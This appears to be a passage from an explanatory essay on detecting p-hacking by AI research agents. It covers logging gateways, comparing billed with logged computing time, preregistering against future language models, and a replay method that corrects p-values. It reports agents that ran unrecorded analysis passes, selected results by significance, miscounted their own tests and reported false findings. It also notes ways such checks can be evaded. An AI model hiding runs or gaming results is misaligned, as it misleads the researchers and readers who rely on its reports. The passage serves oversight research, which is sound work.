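OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, already works much like this. As Thibault and colleagues describe it, researchers develop a script on simulated records and submit it to the platform, which automatically logs and publishes it. The script then runs in the data centres that hold the patients' records. The platform thus documents all the analyses run on the real data.

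Other designs rely less on the owner's honesty. *STAR* (2019) computes statistical tests on encrypted data with a certifying authority split among several parties, so that auditors can later review everything the researchers did. Its developers evaluated four common tests, and the tutoring study's matching and weighting methods would need to be adapted to it. *PeQES* (2021) runs a preregistered study inside a sealed part of an Intel processor and enforces the registered analysis. The prototype was noticeably slower than ordinary software, though its developers consider the difference negligible in practice.

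Researchers who hold their own data can imitate a gateway. For *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), the researchers created a one-time marker and a log entry before each access to real outcome data. They published the order of events, from registration to the first outcome statistic, and the number of times they read the data. They also disclosed that the registry approved one registration only after they had accessed the data. This procedure guards well against carelessness, but readers still have to trust that the researchers used no other copy of the data.

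### Comparing logged and billed computing time

Unrecorded runs still use computing time, which adds to the bill. Suppose the agent runs the tutoring study on a slow rented machine where each branch takes two minutes, so the 192 branches take 6.4 hours. If the log accounts for 6.4 hours but the cloud provider bills for 19.2, the extra 12.8 hours would be enough time for two more full passes, which is what the agent in the opening example ran.

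A gap between the bill and the log is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that runs are missing from the record. The agent may have spent those hours cleaning data or fixing bugs, or left the machine idle. Giving each project its own account and logging setup and debugging leaves less of the bill unexplained. A bill that matches the log is also limited evidence, because runs billed to another account wouldn't appear on it.

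This comparison works best when each branch takes a lot of computing time, as the training runs in InnovationEval do. An ordinary regression can run too quickly to make a noticeable difference to the total. In some of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. For quick analyses, the AI provider's record of the agent's sessions may be more useful than the bill for running the code.

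### Committing to data or a model that does not yet exist

The agent could register its grid now and run it on next year's pupils. Their scores don't exist yet, so the agent can't try out analyses on them before registering. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved on their starting code using one year's data, but the gains shrank by two thirds on a later year's data. Waiting for new scores would delay the tutoring study by a year, and a weaker result might also mean that the programme itself had changed.

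When a language model produces part of the data, the wait can be much shorter. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) address the problem that researchers can keep adjusting a model's prompt and settings until it gives the answer they want. Under their protocol, the researcher finalises the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, then waits for the first eligible release and runs the analysis on it.

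Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each of 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

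In the review task, 17 of 23 manipulations (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diet task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on it. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for an eligible model. When the researchers built a real difference into the diet data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

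The diet figures need some care because the 53% threshold is low. With 100 pairs, a conventional significance test would require 59%. About a quarter of all usable results in that task reached 53%, as did 27% of those that followed a successful manipulation. So a combination that worked on one model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is the protocol's purpose. But even a researcher who gained nothing from the search would have had about a one in four chance of a false result at that threshold.

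Waiting for a newer model without committing to a procedure wouldn't work, because at least one combination succeeded on four of the six models released after the registration. As with manifests, a researcher could privately register many procedures and report the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that registries limit this by blocking near-duplicates or making registrations public after a set period.

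In the tutoring study, the protocol could cover the language model's essay grades, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing a definition of absence after seeing the test scores, because those scores already exist.

### Measuring selection by replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues measure how much the agent's choice depends on the results and correct the p-value accordingly, rather than trying to find the earlier runs. They can do this because an agent, unlike a person, can start again from the same instructions with no memory of the first attempt.

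The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with a p-value, *u*.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth of the data, and run the agent's finished program on each. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most *u*, and the rest.
3. They give a fresh copy of the agent the original instructions and one of the subsamples, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. They repeat this for many subsamples of both kinds.
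4. They compare how often the agent chose that analysis in the two groups.

Let *a*₁ be the share of replays on favourable subsamples in which the agent makes the same choice, and *a*₀ the share on the others. The selection multiplier λ and the corrected p-value are

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda u$$

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 40% of the favourable replays and 10% of the others. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is 0.03 or lower in 3% of data sets, so the agent would choose this analysis in 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 10% = 10.9% of data sets. The multiplier is 40 / 10.9, or about 3.7, and the corrected p-value is 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03. If it had chosen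 the analysis only in favourable replays, the corrected p-value would be 1.

In the simulated trial, this correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. The team then took data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment or invented one, so that it could have no effect. On these data, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. When the team replaced the agent with a simple program whose selection rule they knew exactly, the corrected rate was 4.2%. All the agent tests of the correction's error rate used GPT-6-Luna, so they don't show how well the correction works for other agents.

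The correction also misses some real effects. When the team gave the employment programme a true effect of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 replays for each data set. In 19 of the 99 usable data sets, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the team couldn't estimate a corrected value and counted the finding as not significant.

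Agents often correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran, but this correction isn't reliable. In an analysis of a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. Even a complete log can't include the analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, compared with 0.70 from the agent's own count.

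On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It looked at about 30 results but did not lead with the most significant one. In the simulated trial, the same model reported false findings 74% of the time, so a reader can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one task will behave well on another.

### What the replay method takes on trust

The method assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent". A reader checking for misreporting can't make that assumption, so the method supplements the log and the code review, which can confirm what the agent ran. Gunsilius and colleagues also suggest having a stronger model review a weaker agent's statements about whether two analyses match.

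It also assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. In one test, the team told an agent to report a particular regression whatever its result. The multiplier was exactly 1, so the p-value stayed at 0.026. That regression had the most negative result of the 108 on the full data. If someone had written the instruction after seeing all 108 results, the selection would have been severe and the correction would not have adjusted for it.

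Prompts can change an agent's conclusions while barely changing its estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly moved. Hints about the expected result now have less effect than they did. Miao and colleagues had found that agents leaned towards a belief stated in their instructions. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated that experiment, they found the same effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

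Finally, the method corrects a single p-value, while a multiverse reports a share of branches. It might still apply to a test of the whole grid, such as the comparison with shuffled data that Simonsohn and colleagues used for the hurricanes. The researchers would replay the agent's choice of grid and check whether it chose the same grid more often when that test looked favourable. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would be slow, because 500 shuffles would require about 96,000 estimates for each subsample.

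### The cost to exploration

Tight control of data and computing limits exploration, which is how researchers often learn what a variable means or notice an unexpected pattern. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* lists the loss of flexibility as one difficulty of preregistration. Gunsilius and colleagues object that fixing every analysis in advance removes much of what makes agents useful.

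The plan to release a subset first could lead some researchers to use other data. Thibault and colleagues surveyed users of a large British study of parents and children about this plan. Of those who answered, 26% said it would make them less willing to use the data, and 45% disagreed. Some feared that it would take too much time or that a subset would contain too few cases of a rare outcome. Only 9% of the researchers contacted completed the survey, so these percentages are rough.

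Exploration can also correct a claim. The agents that replaced their marketable claims with negative results did so after running more experiments. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents, which can run analyses with little effort, to look for results that would refute a hypothesis.

The gateway can allow unlimited exploratory runs if it labels and counts them. The tutoring report might then state that the agent ran 384 exploratory branches on 500 pupils, chose the 20% definition of absence, and ran the registered grid of 192 branches once on the other 4,500. Readers can see from the count how widely the agent searched, but not how much to discount the result. Using separate pupils matters more than the count, because the agent couldn't have chosen its definition to suit scores it hadn't seen.
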